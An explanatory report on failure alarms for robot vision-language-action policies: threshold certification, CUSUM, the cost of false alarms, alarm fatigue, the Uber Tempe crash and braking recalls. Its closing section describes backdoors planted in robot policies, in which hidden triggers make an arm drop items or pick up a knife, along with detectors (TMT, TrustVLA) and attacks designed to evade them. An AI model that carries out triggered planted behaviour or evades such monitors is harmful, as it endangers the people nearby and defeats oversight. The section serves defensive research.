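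Podolinsky and colleagues limit both false alarms and missed or late detections for VLA-TuG, their probe of a policy's activations. They use Learn-then-Test, a procedure that checks many candidate thresholds on recorded successes and failures. It keeps a threshold only if the results would be surprising if the true false-alarm rate were above its target, and also surprising if the true rate of early detection (by the time of the failure) were below its target. From the thresholds it keeps, it picks the one that detects the most failures early.

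In a simplified case, 22 good folds and four failures can be enough data. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate were above 10%, the chance of no alarms in 22 good folds would be below 0.9^22, or 9.8%. If its true early-detection rate were below 50%, the chance of catching all four failures in time would be below 6.3%. A threshold with both results would therefore pass two separate tests at 90% confidence. The full procedure needs somewhat stronger evidence because it checks two rates and many thresholds.

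Learn-then-Test can also find that no threshold passes. On the simulated Libero-X tasks, it found no passing threshold in four to seven of 14 runs, depending on the targets. This result warns the engineer before deployment that the probe can't deliver what the application needs. An ordinary conformal threshold gives no such warning about misses.

On familiar tasks, both bounds held in every certified run. A constant conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57–71% of runs, which is unsurprising because its guarantee holds on average. The calculation for 19 folds gave 62%.

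On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's false-alarm bound held in 40–86% of certified runs and its early-detection bound in 57–90%, depending on the targets. The constant conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs. This comparison favours VLA-TuG because the certified runs exclude those in which the probe did worst. Most targets had only seven to ten certified runs, so Podolinsky and colleagues describe the percentages as trends. The false-alarm targets were also lenient, ranging from 10% to 50%, and even a 10% target would allow the laundry 39 needless stops a day.

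### Small changes that last

All these thresholds apply to a rollout's peak score. A small but lasting rise may never produce an unusual peak, but it becomes obvious once enough scores have accumulated. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, detects such changes. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

CUSUM needs two distributions for the score x: f₀ for normal operation and f₁ for operation after the change. At each step, it updates a sum C:

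Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)])

The logarithm is positive when the score fits the changed distribution better and negative when it fits the normal one better. The alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold h. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long period of normal operation from building up a large negative total that would hide a later change, and keeps C from growing merely because a rollout is long.

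Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault beginning at step 5 raises the mean to 1. The logarithm then simplifies to x − 0.5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Sum C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The score at step 3 is higher than two of the scores after the fault, but the sum soon returns to zero. After step 5, the sum rises with only one small drop.

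The average rise per step after a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how different f₁ is from f₀. To keep false alarms at least γ steps apart on average, it is enough to set h to ln γ. A sum that rises by D per step then takes about

delay ≈ ln γ / D

steps to reach the threshold. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no method can have a shorter worst-case delay than this.

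When the mean of a bell curve shifts by m standard deviations, D is m²/2. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, ln γ is 9.2, so the formula gives a delay of 18 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and about 1,840 for a shift of a tenth. Both delays can be shorter, especially the second, because the threshold ln γ is higher than it needs to be. By a standard approximation, thresholds of about 7.4 for the larger shift and 3.9 for the smaller one are enough to keep false alarms 10,000 steps apart on average, and they reduce the delays to about 15 and 600 steps.

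A good fold takes 50 replannings on average, so the laundry arm computes about 20,000 scores a day, and this setting would cause about two false alarms a day. CUSUM would usually detect the larger shift within a single fold. It would detect the smaller one after about twelve folds, provided the sum carries over from one fold to the next. That is too late for the first towels but soon enough to reveal a slipped camera or a gripper that is wearing out.

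An engineer who finds an alarm too slow will usually gain more from improving the score than from lowering the threshold. According to the formula, making false alarms a hundred times rarer raises ln γ from 9.2 to 13.8, which lengthens the delay by only half. Doubling the shift that a fault produces in the score cuts the delay to a quarter.

Robot scores rarely meet CUSUM's assumptions. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so their scores are not independent. One odd moment can therefore raise the sum several times, which makes false alarms more frequent than the calculation predicts. If the laundry resets the sum at the start of each fold, it can avoid this problem by recording the peak of C in 19 good folds and setting h by rank. This works because ranking the peaks doesn't require the steps within a fold to be independent.

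The engineer also has to choose f₁ without knowing what the next fault will look like. A common choice is the smallest shift worth detecting, but the sum then reacts to large shifts more slowly than it could. If a failure doesn't change the distribution of scores, as may happen with a fold three centimetres off, D is zero and the alarm sounds no sooner than it would by chance, whatever the threshold.

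## What false alarms cost and when an alarm is worth acting on

Good folds at the laundry outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so even if an alarm has a low false-alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose it catches 90% of bad folds and sounds on 5% of good ones. In a day with 8 bad folds and 392 good ones, it sounds about 27 times, and about 20 of those alarms are false.

With p for the share of rollouts that fail, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

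real share = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Alarm | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 90%, f = 5% | 7.2 | 19.6 | 27% |
| d = 91%, f = 35% | 7.3 | 137.2 | 5% |
| d = 90%, f = 1% | 7.2 | 3.9 | 65% |
| d = 90%, f = 5%, but the arm fails in only 0.2% of folds | 0.7 | 20.0 | 3% |

The second row uses the rates FIPER reached with its most sensitive threshold. A worker who answered every alarm would find a spoiled towel about once in 20 visits. In the last row, retraining has made the arm ten times more reliable, so nearly all the alarms are false, even though the alarm itself is no worse.

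Tests of robot alarms can hide this problem because many include about as many failures as successes. In such a test, the alarm in the first row would be right 95% of the time.

An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth having if a needless stop does little harm and a timely one prevents a lot of damage. To judge whether it is, an engineer has to know what would have happened if the robot had not stopped.

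### Replaying a rollout with a different response

If a real robot stops when an alarm sounds, nobody can observe whether it would have succeeded by carrying on. A simulator can be reset to the same moment to test both options. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this with two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated manipulation tasks. They ran 1,562 rollouts, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten time steps. They then ran 128,340 continuations, which they call branches, from 10,083 of these saved states.

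In each branch, either the policy continued or the arm followed a fixed recovery script before the policy resumed. During the script, the arm froze for eight steps, in some cases lowered and opened its gripper, then drew back and paused. Small random changes to the arm's movements made the branches differ. Each branch had to finish within the original limit of 220 steps, so time spent on recovery left less for the task.

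The researchers called a state recoverable if the chance of success from it was at least 50%. They estimated that chance by running four branches from each state and response, or 16 where the result was close. The estimate was cautious, so a state didn't qualify if exactly half of its branches succeeded. The last recoverable state in a rollout is the latest point at which a rescue is possible.

The first two rows of the table come from LIBERO-Plus, a version of the simulated LIBERO tasks with added disturbances. For the other two rows, the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements.

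| Policy | Failures | Rescuable by continuing | Rescuable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

With both responses available, 34 of the 66 failures in the first row were rescuable. The other 32 never reached a state from which either response could recover, so even the earliest alarm could not have saved them. The script worsened results for the noisy policies, perhaps because it used up time they needed to correct themselves.

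The chance of a rescue also disappeared early. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the median last step at which a rescue could still work was 44 when the policy continued and 64 with the script. When the policy continued, that last step came a median of seven steps after the first attempt to grasp the object and 34 steps before the arm dropped it, in rollouts where those events happened. Somebody watching the video might not have noticed anything wrong by then. One alarm in the study, which counts how long the gripper has hardly moved, sounded at step 133 on average in failed rollouts.

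This lateness is weaker evidence against the alarm than it appears. For OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also come after the latest point in about 73% of rescuable failures. The latest point can also be hard to define, because in eight of 20 failures that the researchers sampled more heavily, the chance of a scripted rescue fell and then rose again. It also depends on the deadline. In a preliminary check, restarting π0.5's time limit from each saved state moved the latest point back by a median of 30 steps.

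### Deriving the break-even rate

An alarm can be useful even when nothing can rescue the attempt, because stopping early lets the robot reset and retry sooner. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many false alarms this benefit can offset. They measure every penalty in resets, so a reset counts as 1 and each time step as a small amount c.

Without an alarm, an attempt of average length L costs cL to run. It fails with probability p, and the robot then needs a reset, which costs 1, and a new attempt. The average cost C of eventually completing the task is therefore C = cL + p(1 + C), so C = (cL + p)/(1 − p).

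If the robot stops and resets whenever the alarm sounds, an attempt that was going to fail ends at step t_d instead of running to its full length T_f. The robot would have needed the reset and the new attempt anyway, so the alarm saves only the running time, c(T_f − t_d).

If the attempt was going to succeed, the alarm ends it at step t_fa instead of step T_s. This also saves a little running time, but the robot now needs a reset and a new attempt. The net cost is 1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa).

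Real alarms occur in a share pd of attempts and false ones in a share (1 − p)f. At the break-even rate f*, the savings equal the costs:

pd · c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p)f* · [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

Rearranging gives:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] · d · c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

The table shows the values for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, using the alarm that detects a lack of movement.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
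|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Detection rate | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one time step, in resets | 0.00103 |
| T_f | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average step at which a real alarm sounds | 133.0 |
| T_s | Average length that the wrongly stopped attempts would have had | 116.0 steps |
| t_fa | Average step at which a false alarm sounds | 61.9 |
| C | Average cost of completing a task without an alarm | 0.2972 |

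The researchers chose c so that a typical successful attempt, which lasts 97 steps, counts as a tenth of a reset. A caught failure therefore saves 87 × 0.00103, or 0.090 resets. A false alarm adds 1 + 0.297 − 0.056, or 1.241 resets, which cancels the savings from nearly 14 caught failures. The break-even rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090/1.241, or 1.01%.

The researchers set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, this alarm would stop 121 failures early, saving about 11 resets, but it would also raise 63 false alarms, wasting about 78 resets. The net loss is 0.0835 resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139).

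### Why an ideal detector has so little room

An ideal detector would catch every failure at the first step (d = 1, t_d = 0). Stopping each failure would then save all 220 steps, or 0.227 resets. A false alarm near the end of a good attempt saves no running time and wastes the full 1.297 resets. Because successes are more than six times as common as failures, the break-even rate is only 0.159 × 0.227/1.297, or 2.8%.

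It rises to 3.3% if the false alarms come early in long attempts that would have succeeded. For π0.5, which failed less often, the range is 2.0% to 2.4%. Even predicting failures perfectly has limited value here because it doesn't prevent the failure or the reset.

The limit on false alarms would be even lower for the laundry arm, because only 2% of its folds fail. Suppose a good fold takes 50 replannings and costs a tenth as much as a reset, and a failed attempt takes 75 replannings. Even an ideal detector would then be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 0.27%, or about one false alarm a day. Guaranteeing a rate that low by ranking scores would take more than 360 calibration folds.

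Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried several other alarms, including one modelled on SAFE. In 15 combinations of alarm and test set, they never found clear evidence that stopping and resetting cost less than ignoring the alarm. Yet five standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured the alarms in 61 of 75 comparisons. The SAFE-style alarm did especially badly on cost because its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5%, against a target of 5%.

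Elapsed time explains part of this disagreement. All 262 failures ran to the 220-step limit, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. Several studies of activation probes lack this comparison with a plain timer. When the researchers used only scores from early in each attempt, the movement alarm's AUROC fell from 97.9% to 63.7%.

With the deliberately weakened policies, the SAFE-style alarm saved money in three of six tests. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per task, with a policy that failed in 34% of attempts. Running the recovery script after an alarm, instead of resetting, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, though the tests still didn't establish an overall gain with the stronger policies.

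The exact weight given to time matters less than the 220-step limit. The researchers counted the time for a typical successful attempt as anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the movement alarm still lost between 0.087 and 0.055 resets per task. The step limit matters more because it caps the time that any alarm can save. An arm that could otherwise stay stuck all night would benefit far more from a stop. Giving every reset the same penalty also doesn't suit a robot that has just knocked over a shelf.

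### Adding the cost of an injury

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted only time and resets, and they acknowledge that real hardware may bring damage and other costs. Their formula can include these with one more symbol. Let H be the average harm, in resets, from a failure that runs its course. A caught failure now saves H as well as running time. The cost C also rises, by pH/(1 − p), because the replacement attempt may itself fail and hurt someone. The break-even rate becomes:

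f* = [p / (1 − p)] · d · [c(T_f − t_d) + H] / [1 + C + pH/(1 − p) − c(T_s − t_fa)]

Suppose an injury is as bad as 10,000 resets. This ratio is invented, but it shows how quickly the case for acting on the same movement alarm changes.

| Failures that would injure someone | H | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10.9% |
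| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 49.8% |

At its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the alarm would break even if about one failure in 17,000 injured someone. As H becomes very large, the break-even false-alarm rate approaches the detection rate, 87.9%. When injury is all that matters, stopping is worthwhile as long as the alarm is more likely to sound in a failure than in a success. The same alarm could therefore waste time on an arm behind a fence but be worth having on one beside a worker.

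This calculation assumes that the alarm catches dangerous failures as often as harmless ones, and soon enough to prevent the injury. If the arm hits someone at step 50, an alarm at step 133 is too late. If the alarm comes in time for only a tenth of the dangerous failures it detects, only a tenth of H should count toward the savings.

The calculation also assumes that stopping is harmless, but whether it is depends on the fallback. If each stop causes harm G on average, G reduces the benefit of each real alarm and adds to the loss from each false one. With H at 1 and G at 0.5, the break-even rate falls from 10.9% to 4.3%. If G is larger than H and the saved time combined, even an alarm that never sounds falsely does more harm than good.

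A manager may reasonably refuse to put a price on injuries. The laundry could then use one alarm for spoiled towels, with a threshold based on cost, and a more sensitive one for danger, even though it would cause many more needless stops.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The discussion so far has assumed that every alarm gets a response. When a person has to respond, false alarms can also cause real ones to go unanswered. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms to a fail-safe approach, in which designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events. Operators who experience frequent false alarms may come to trust the system less, then respond more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf phenomenon.

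Hospitals have plenty of experience with false alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compares two groups of 15 care providers, one using the default alarm settings on patient monitors and the other using settings adjusted to the patients' conditions. The adjusted settings produced fewer alarms, and the providers responded to them at a significantly higher rate. Across all 30 people, those who felt a heavier workload from alarms answered fewer of them. The correlation was −0.54, so workload accounted for 29% of the variation in response. But adjusting the settings presumably changed both the number of alarms and how often they mattered, so we can't tell from the comparison whether providers ignored alarms because they distrusted them or because there were too many to answer.

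*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a research review, cites one study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many alarms went unanswered.

Experiments on drivers give mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments in which people looked for road hazards using imperfect sound cues. In the first, the only errors were missing cues. The second added false cues, and participants then ignored the cues whether their overall reliability was high or low. Earlier studies by Bliss and Acton and by Wickens and Dixon had instead found that people performed better with more reliable warnings. Others found that compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. In one, people who had learned to ignore the system because of its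 false alarms were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

These results are too inconsistent for an engineer to predict a response rate from a false-alarm rate, so the laundry would have to log how many alarms its own staff answer and how quickly. If they answered a random half of the alarms, an alarm that detects 90% of failures would stop 45% of them.

Ignoring an alarm can also be sensible. With the costs in *RESCUE*, an operator would have saved money by ignoring the movement alarm altogether. But staff who get used to ignoring one alarm may start ignoring another that protects people, especially if both make the same sound.

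Sounding the alarm earlier doesn't necessarily help. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that an early alert gives people more time to prepare but is more likely to be false, since the threat may disappear. Robot alarms have the same problem when the chance to rescue the task ends soon after the first grasp, before there is much evidence of failure.

### Braking held back in Tempe

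Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but it can use up the time needed to respond. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, gives the sequence of events.

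| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 45 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An "unknown object" is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A "bicycle" is in the car's path, steering round it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
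| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore didn't recognise that she was crossing the road until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It applied to emergencies that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to deal with the emergency, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone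 and looked up about a second before impact.

Removing the delay alone might not have helped much, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit still in place, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. Immediate full braking might have prevented the collision or made it much less severe. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from her when the delay began. The police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took hold.

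Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard when the permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, even though braking hard would have reduced the speed of impact. The company changed this after the crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, and its failure to address automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The investigators also criticised the restriction on emergency braking and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Concern about false alarms was one of several factors in the crash. The one-second check took up most of the 1.2 seconds left before impact, and the only backup during that second was an operator who had received no warning.

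### Braking when the road is clear

Braking hard for a hazard that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has opened several inquiries into this problem. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns Daimler lorries, and *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) concerns two Honda models. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an inquiry into sudden slowing by Tesla's cruise control, which is separate from Tesla's emergency braking. Hyundai recalled cars for a similar fault in 2026, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026).

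| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports of unneeded braking | Reports involving a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler lorries | 250,000 | 347 | 24 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,000 | 376 | 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |

Tesla had by far the most reports and no identified crashes, while about 7% of the Daimler reports involved a crash. The Teslas' behaviour probably explains much of the difference. They typically lost 10–20 mph over one to three seconds and stayed in their lane, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Daimler told NHTSA that most of its false activations were also brief and slowed the lorry by about 5 mph. But some of the first complaints to NHTSA about the lorries describe full braking to a stop in a traffic lane.

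The Tesla inquiry ended in June 2026 without a recall. NHTSA cited the low hazard to drivers and a fall in reports, from 45 in 2024 to three in the first half of 2026. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

These figures are not false-alarm rates, because many drivers never report an incident, publicity can produce a burst of complaints, and not every report is accurate. Still, they give a rough idea of how much lower the acceptable rate is when the stop itself can hurt someone. The Daimler inquiry is based on about one report per 720 lorries, whereas robot researchers commonly aim for one false alarm in every 20 successful rollouts.

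The same inquiries don't count the crashes that automatic braking prevented, which may far outnumber those it caused. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters story, reports that NHTSA expected a rule requiring such brakes on almost all new US cars to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. NHTSA has since proposed delaying the rule from 2029 to 2031. The carmakers' trade association, which is suing to block the rule, says it would make cars drive erratically unless it is substantially changed. The association objects, among other things, to the requirement that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. At that speed, a car has to start braking from farther away, when its sensors have less evidence that the hazard is real.

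A milder first response can make a sensitive alarm practical. The laundry arm could slow down at a low threshold and stop only at a higher one, or when a second signal confirms the problem. If slowing down adds five seconds to a fold, 20 false alarms add less than two minutes a day. This would suit a suspected bad fold, but not a hand in the arm's path, because waiting for the higher threshold or second signal may leave the arm too little time to stop.

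## Detecting hidden triggers planted in a policy

A backdoor is a hidden response planted in a policy. Its trigger can be an object in view, a word in the instruction, or both. The laundry could acquire a backdoor just by installing a policy from a supplier whose training data somebody had tampered with. The arm would fold towels normally until a red mug was on the table, and might then drop the towel or pick up a pair of scissors.

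Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they measure how the policy behaves without the trigger. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored policies on two commercial arms that sorted screws and packed small items. The arms succeeded in 37 of 40 rollouts without the trigger. When the trigger was present, they carried out the planted behaviour, such as dropping a screw while lifting it, in 36 of 40.

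Longer testing helps only if the trigger turns up. Suppose the trigger is a red mug, which is on the table during one in 10,000 folds. A week of testing at 400 folds a day would have a 76% chance of never including the mug. Even if it did appear, staff would see one extra spoiled towel on a day when they expect eight, and would have no reason to suspect the mug.

Some backdoors make a policy less reliable even when the trigger is absent. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, studied a real robot arm that put toy strawberries in a bowl. The original policy succeeded in 26 of 30 rollouts, while the backdoored version succeeded in 17 of 30 without the trigger. Someone comparing the two would notice the drop, but a customer who received only the backdoored version would have nothing to compare it with.

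A planted behaviour can also stay within fixed limits on speed and force. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an arm that smoothly inserts a battery the wrong way round.

### Disrupted tasks, redirected goals and single acts

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors in vision-language-action models and tests it against three backdoors with different effects. The first disrupts the task by making the arm move away from the objects it should be handling. The second redirects the arm to another goal. In a demonstration on a real robot instructed to put a carrot in a pot, the trigger made the arm pick up a knife and carry it to the middle of the workspace. The third makes the gripper open at the wrong moment, while the arm otherwise carries on with the task.

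A disrupted task should be the easiest to detect, because the arm does things that no good rollout contains. A redirected arm is harder to detect because it approaches, grips, lifts and carries an object just as it does in normal work, and the only thing wrong is that it picked up an object nobody asked for, such as a knife. Redirection is especially hard to detect on a task that is new to the alarm, because harmless rollouts of a new task also combine familiar movements with unfamiliar objects.

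### TMT's two scores

TMT learns from trigger-free rollouts of the suspect policy, whether or not they succeed. It needs access to the policy's internal values but doesn't change the policy. Probes trained on failures use similar values, but TMT needs no labelled failures.

The first score measures whether the policy's input looks normal. At each replanning, the policy converts the camera images and the instruction into N tokens, each a list of d numbers. TMT scores these tokens, X, in nearly the same way as the one-step version of logpZO, Xu and colleagues' novelty score. It trains a network f on mixtures of tokens and noise, and the score is the network's error on the tokens alone:

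input score = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (Nd)

The main addition to logpZO is c, the average token from the previous replanning, which gives the network information about what the robot saw a moment earlier. In tests of redirected goals on familiar tasks, including c raised the detection rate from 89.8% to 95.4% and cut false alarms from 1.6% to 0.6%.

The second score measures whether the tokens change in the usual way as they pass through the policy's layers. If Hₗ stands for the tokens entering layer l, the change that the layer makes is:

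Δₗ = (Hₗ₊₁ − Hₗ) / σₗ

Dividing by σₗ, the typical size of a change at that layer, makes layers comparable. A second network learns to predict Δₗ from Hₗ. Suppose one number in a token normally goes from 3 to 5, so the network predicts a change of 2. If the number goes from 3 to 9 when the mug is present, the change is 6 and the squared error is 16. The score averages the squared errors of only the worst-predicted tokens, presumably so that the many normal tokens don't dilute the effect of a small trigger.

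The full procedure is:

1. Train both networks on harmless rollouts of a few tasks.
2. Keep running the policy on those tasks until the input score flags a suspicious rollout.
3. Check whether the layer changes in that rollout are also abnormal. If they are, treat it as a confirmed incident and choose the layer with the most abnormal change.
4. Set a threshold for each score from other harmless rollouts. For the input score, this is the 99th percentile of the rollouts' highest scores plus a margin.
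5. From then on, monitor the input score and the change at the chosen layer, and sound the alarm if either exceeds its threshold.

### Results on unseen tasks

The researchers trained TMT on harmless rollouts of three tasks from the simulated Libero-10 suite and tested it on the suite's other tasks, using a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT. They also trained several failure alarms on the same kind of data to detect backdoors. These included random network distillation (RND), which here used only the robot's joint and gripper state, and ReDiffuser. ReDiffuser is a related score that another team designed for choosing between a planner's proposals. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

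| Alarm | Disrupted task | Redirected goal | Gripper opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER (novelty score only) | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| logpZO | 0% / 2.9% | 0.3% / 41.4% | 10.0% / 40.0% |
| RND | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |

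Almost all of TMT's advantage on redirected goals comes from its second score, the layer score. Used alone, the layer score caught 83.4% of those rollouts, while the input score caught 0.6%. For gripper opening, the layer score caught 73.6% and the input score 15.2%. Either score alone caught every disrupted task. The way tokens change between layers apparently varies less from task to task than the tokens themselves do.

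The failure alarms often did worse than chance. With logpZO, a redirected rollout scored higher than a harmless one only 13.8% of the time. One possible reason is that harmless rollouts of new tasks contain a lot of novelty, while a redirected arm keeps doing the same simple thing. On disrupted tasks, FIPER's novelty score ranked essentially every triggered rollout below every harmless one, which is the reverse of the order the alarm relies on.

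The researchers used FIPER's novelty score but left out its other score, which measures uncertainty in action plans. Römer and colleagues' full system raises an alarm only when both scores are high, so at the same threshold it could not have caught more than the novelty score did. It could also miss a redirected policy whose plans are consistent.

Some alarms had a useful score but a poor threshold. FIPER's novelty score ranked a gripper-opening rollout above a harmless one 95.5% of the time, yet the alarm caught only 26% of the gripper-opening rollouts. A lower threshold would have caught more, but an engineer who had recordings only from familiar tasks would not know how far to lower it.

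### When the alarm knows the task

The failure alarms did much better when the training rollouts covered every task in the test:

| Alarm | Disrupted task | Redirected goal | Gripper opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 1.6% | 95.4% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.3% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.2% | 18.6% / 22.2% | 10.0% / 21.9% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 3.6% | 69.0% / 4.4% | 93.8% / 9.4% |
| FIPER (novelty score only) | 30.4% / 5.0% | 69.6% / 3.8% | 100% / 6.9% |
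| logpZO | 100% / 8.8% | 99.6% / 11.6% | 93.8% / 20.0% |
| RND | 99.2% / 3.4% | 85.8% / 3.4% | 60.0% / 4.4% |

The new tasks, rather than the backdoors, therefore caused much of the failure alarms' trouble in the first test. The laundry's arm does one task all day, so an ordinary novelty score calibrated on the laundry's own towels might detect many backdoors, though TMT would still cause fewer needless stops.

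TMT's false-alarm rates on familiar tasks would cause about two to six needless stops a day at the laundry. The 8.6% rate for redirected goals on new tasks would cause about 34 a day. If the mug appears once in 10,000 folds, or every 25 days, this higher rate would produce about 850 false alarms for each real trigger.

The alarm must also come soon enough to prevent harm. TMT detected redirected goals an average of 0.28 replannings after the trigger appeared, but took an average of 5.68 to detect gripper opening on new tasks. If the arm replans five times a second, the longer delay is more than a second, and the arm may already have dropped whatever it was holding. Both averages exclude the rollouts that TMT missed.

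TMT's lead also depends on the policy. In a policy based on π0.5, TMT caught 87.7% of redirected goals with no false alarms, while FIPER's novelty score caught 86.7% with 8% false alarms. In a test on a real WidowX arm, the researchers trained the alarms on two pick-and-place tasks and tested them on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. TMT and RND both caught every redirected rollout with no false alarms, although RND had nearly failed in simulation. FIPER's novelty score also caught them all, but with 26.7% false alarms, and logpZO caught two-thirds with no false alarms. The test shows that detection is possible on hardware, but it's too small and too easy to show that TMT is better than a simpler score.

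### The help TMT gets from a first incident

TMT compared the alarms after the fact, so knowledge of the results could have influenced the choice of settings, even unintentionally. A new test with all settings fixed beforehand would be more convincing.

A larger concern is that TMT uses an incident to choose which layer to monitor. Nobody has to label the incident, but it effectively exposes the layer score to the backdoor before the test on new tasks begins. The paper describes no similar exposure for the other alarms. Until an incident occurs, the laundry would have to rely on the input score, which works well on familiar tasks but caught almost no redirected rollouts on new ones. If the arm first encounters the trigger during a new task, TMT may not yet have chosen a layer to monitor. A false incident could also make it choose the wrong layer.

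None of the three backdoors was designed to evade TMT. An attacker who knew how TMT worked might design one that kept both scores low, but the paper doesn't test this. Fu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on TrustVLA, using backdoors designed to keep its internal measurements close to normal. TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered rollouts in each of two versions of the attack and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the defenders designed both versions, and a determined attacker could try many more.

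The comparison also didn't include an alarm that checks the robot's behaviour against its instruction. A video judge might detect that the arm had picked up a knife instead of a carrot, even if every internal score was normal.

### Finding the trigger and painting over it

TrustVLA tries to remove the trigger from the camera image so that the robot can carry on working. It first looks for a change in how uncertain the policy is about different parts of the image. For each image patch and layer, it calculates

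u = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the number of entries in the model's vocabulary and E is the total strength of the evidence for them. In a normal scene, u varies from patch to patch. Fu and colleagues found that triggers made it nearly uniform in the later layers, which they explain by a shared signal that adds evidence to every patch. If two patches have E equal to V and 2V, their uncertainties are 0.333 and 0.25. Adding 20V to both gives 0.043 and 0.042, so the difference almost disappears.

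TrustVLA combines this sign with two others from the same calculations and sets its threshold using harmless rollouts. If the score is too high, it searches for a small region responsible:

1. It picks out patches to which the policy pays unusually more attention in its later layers.
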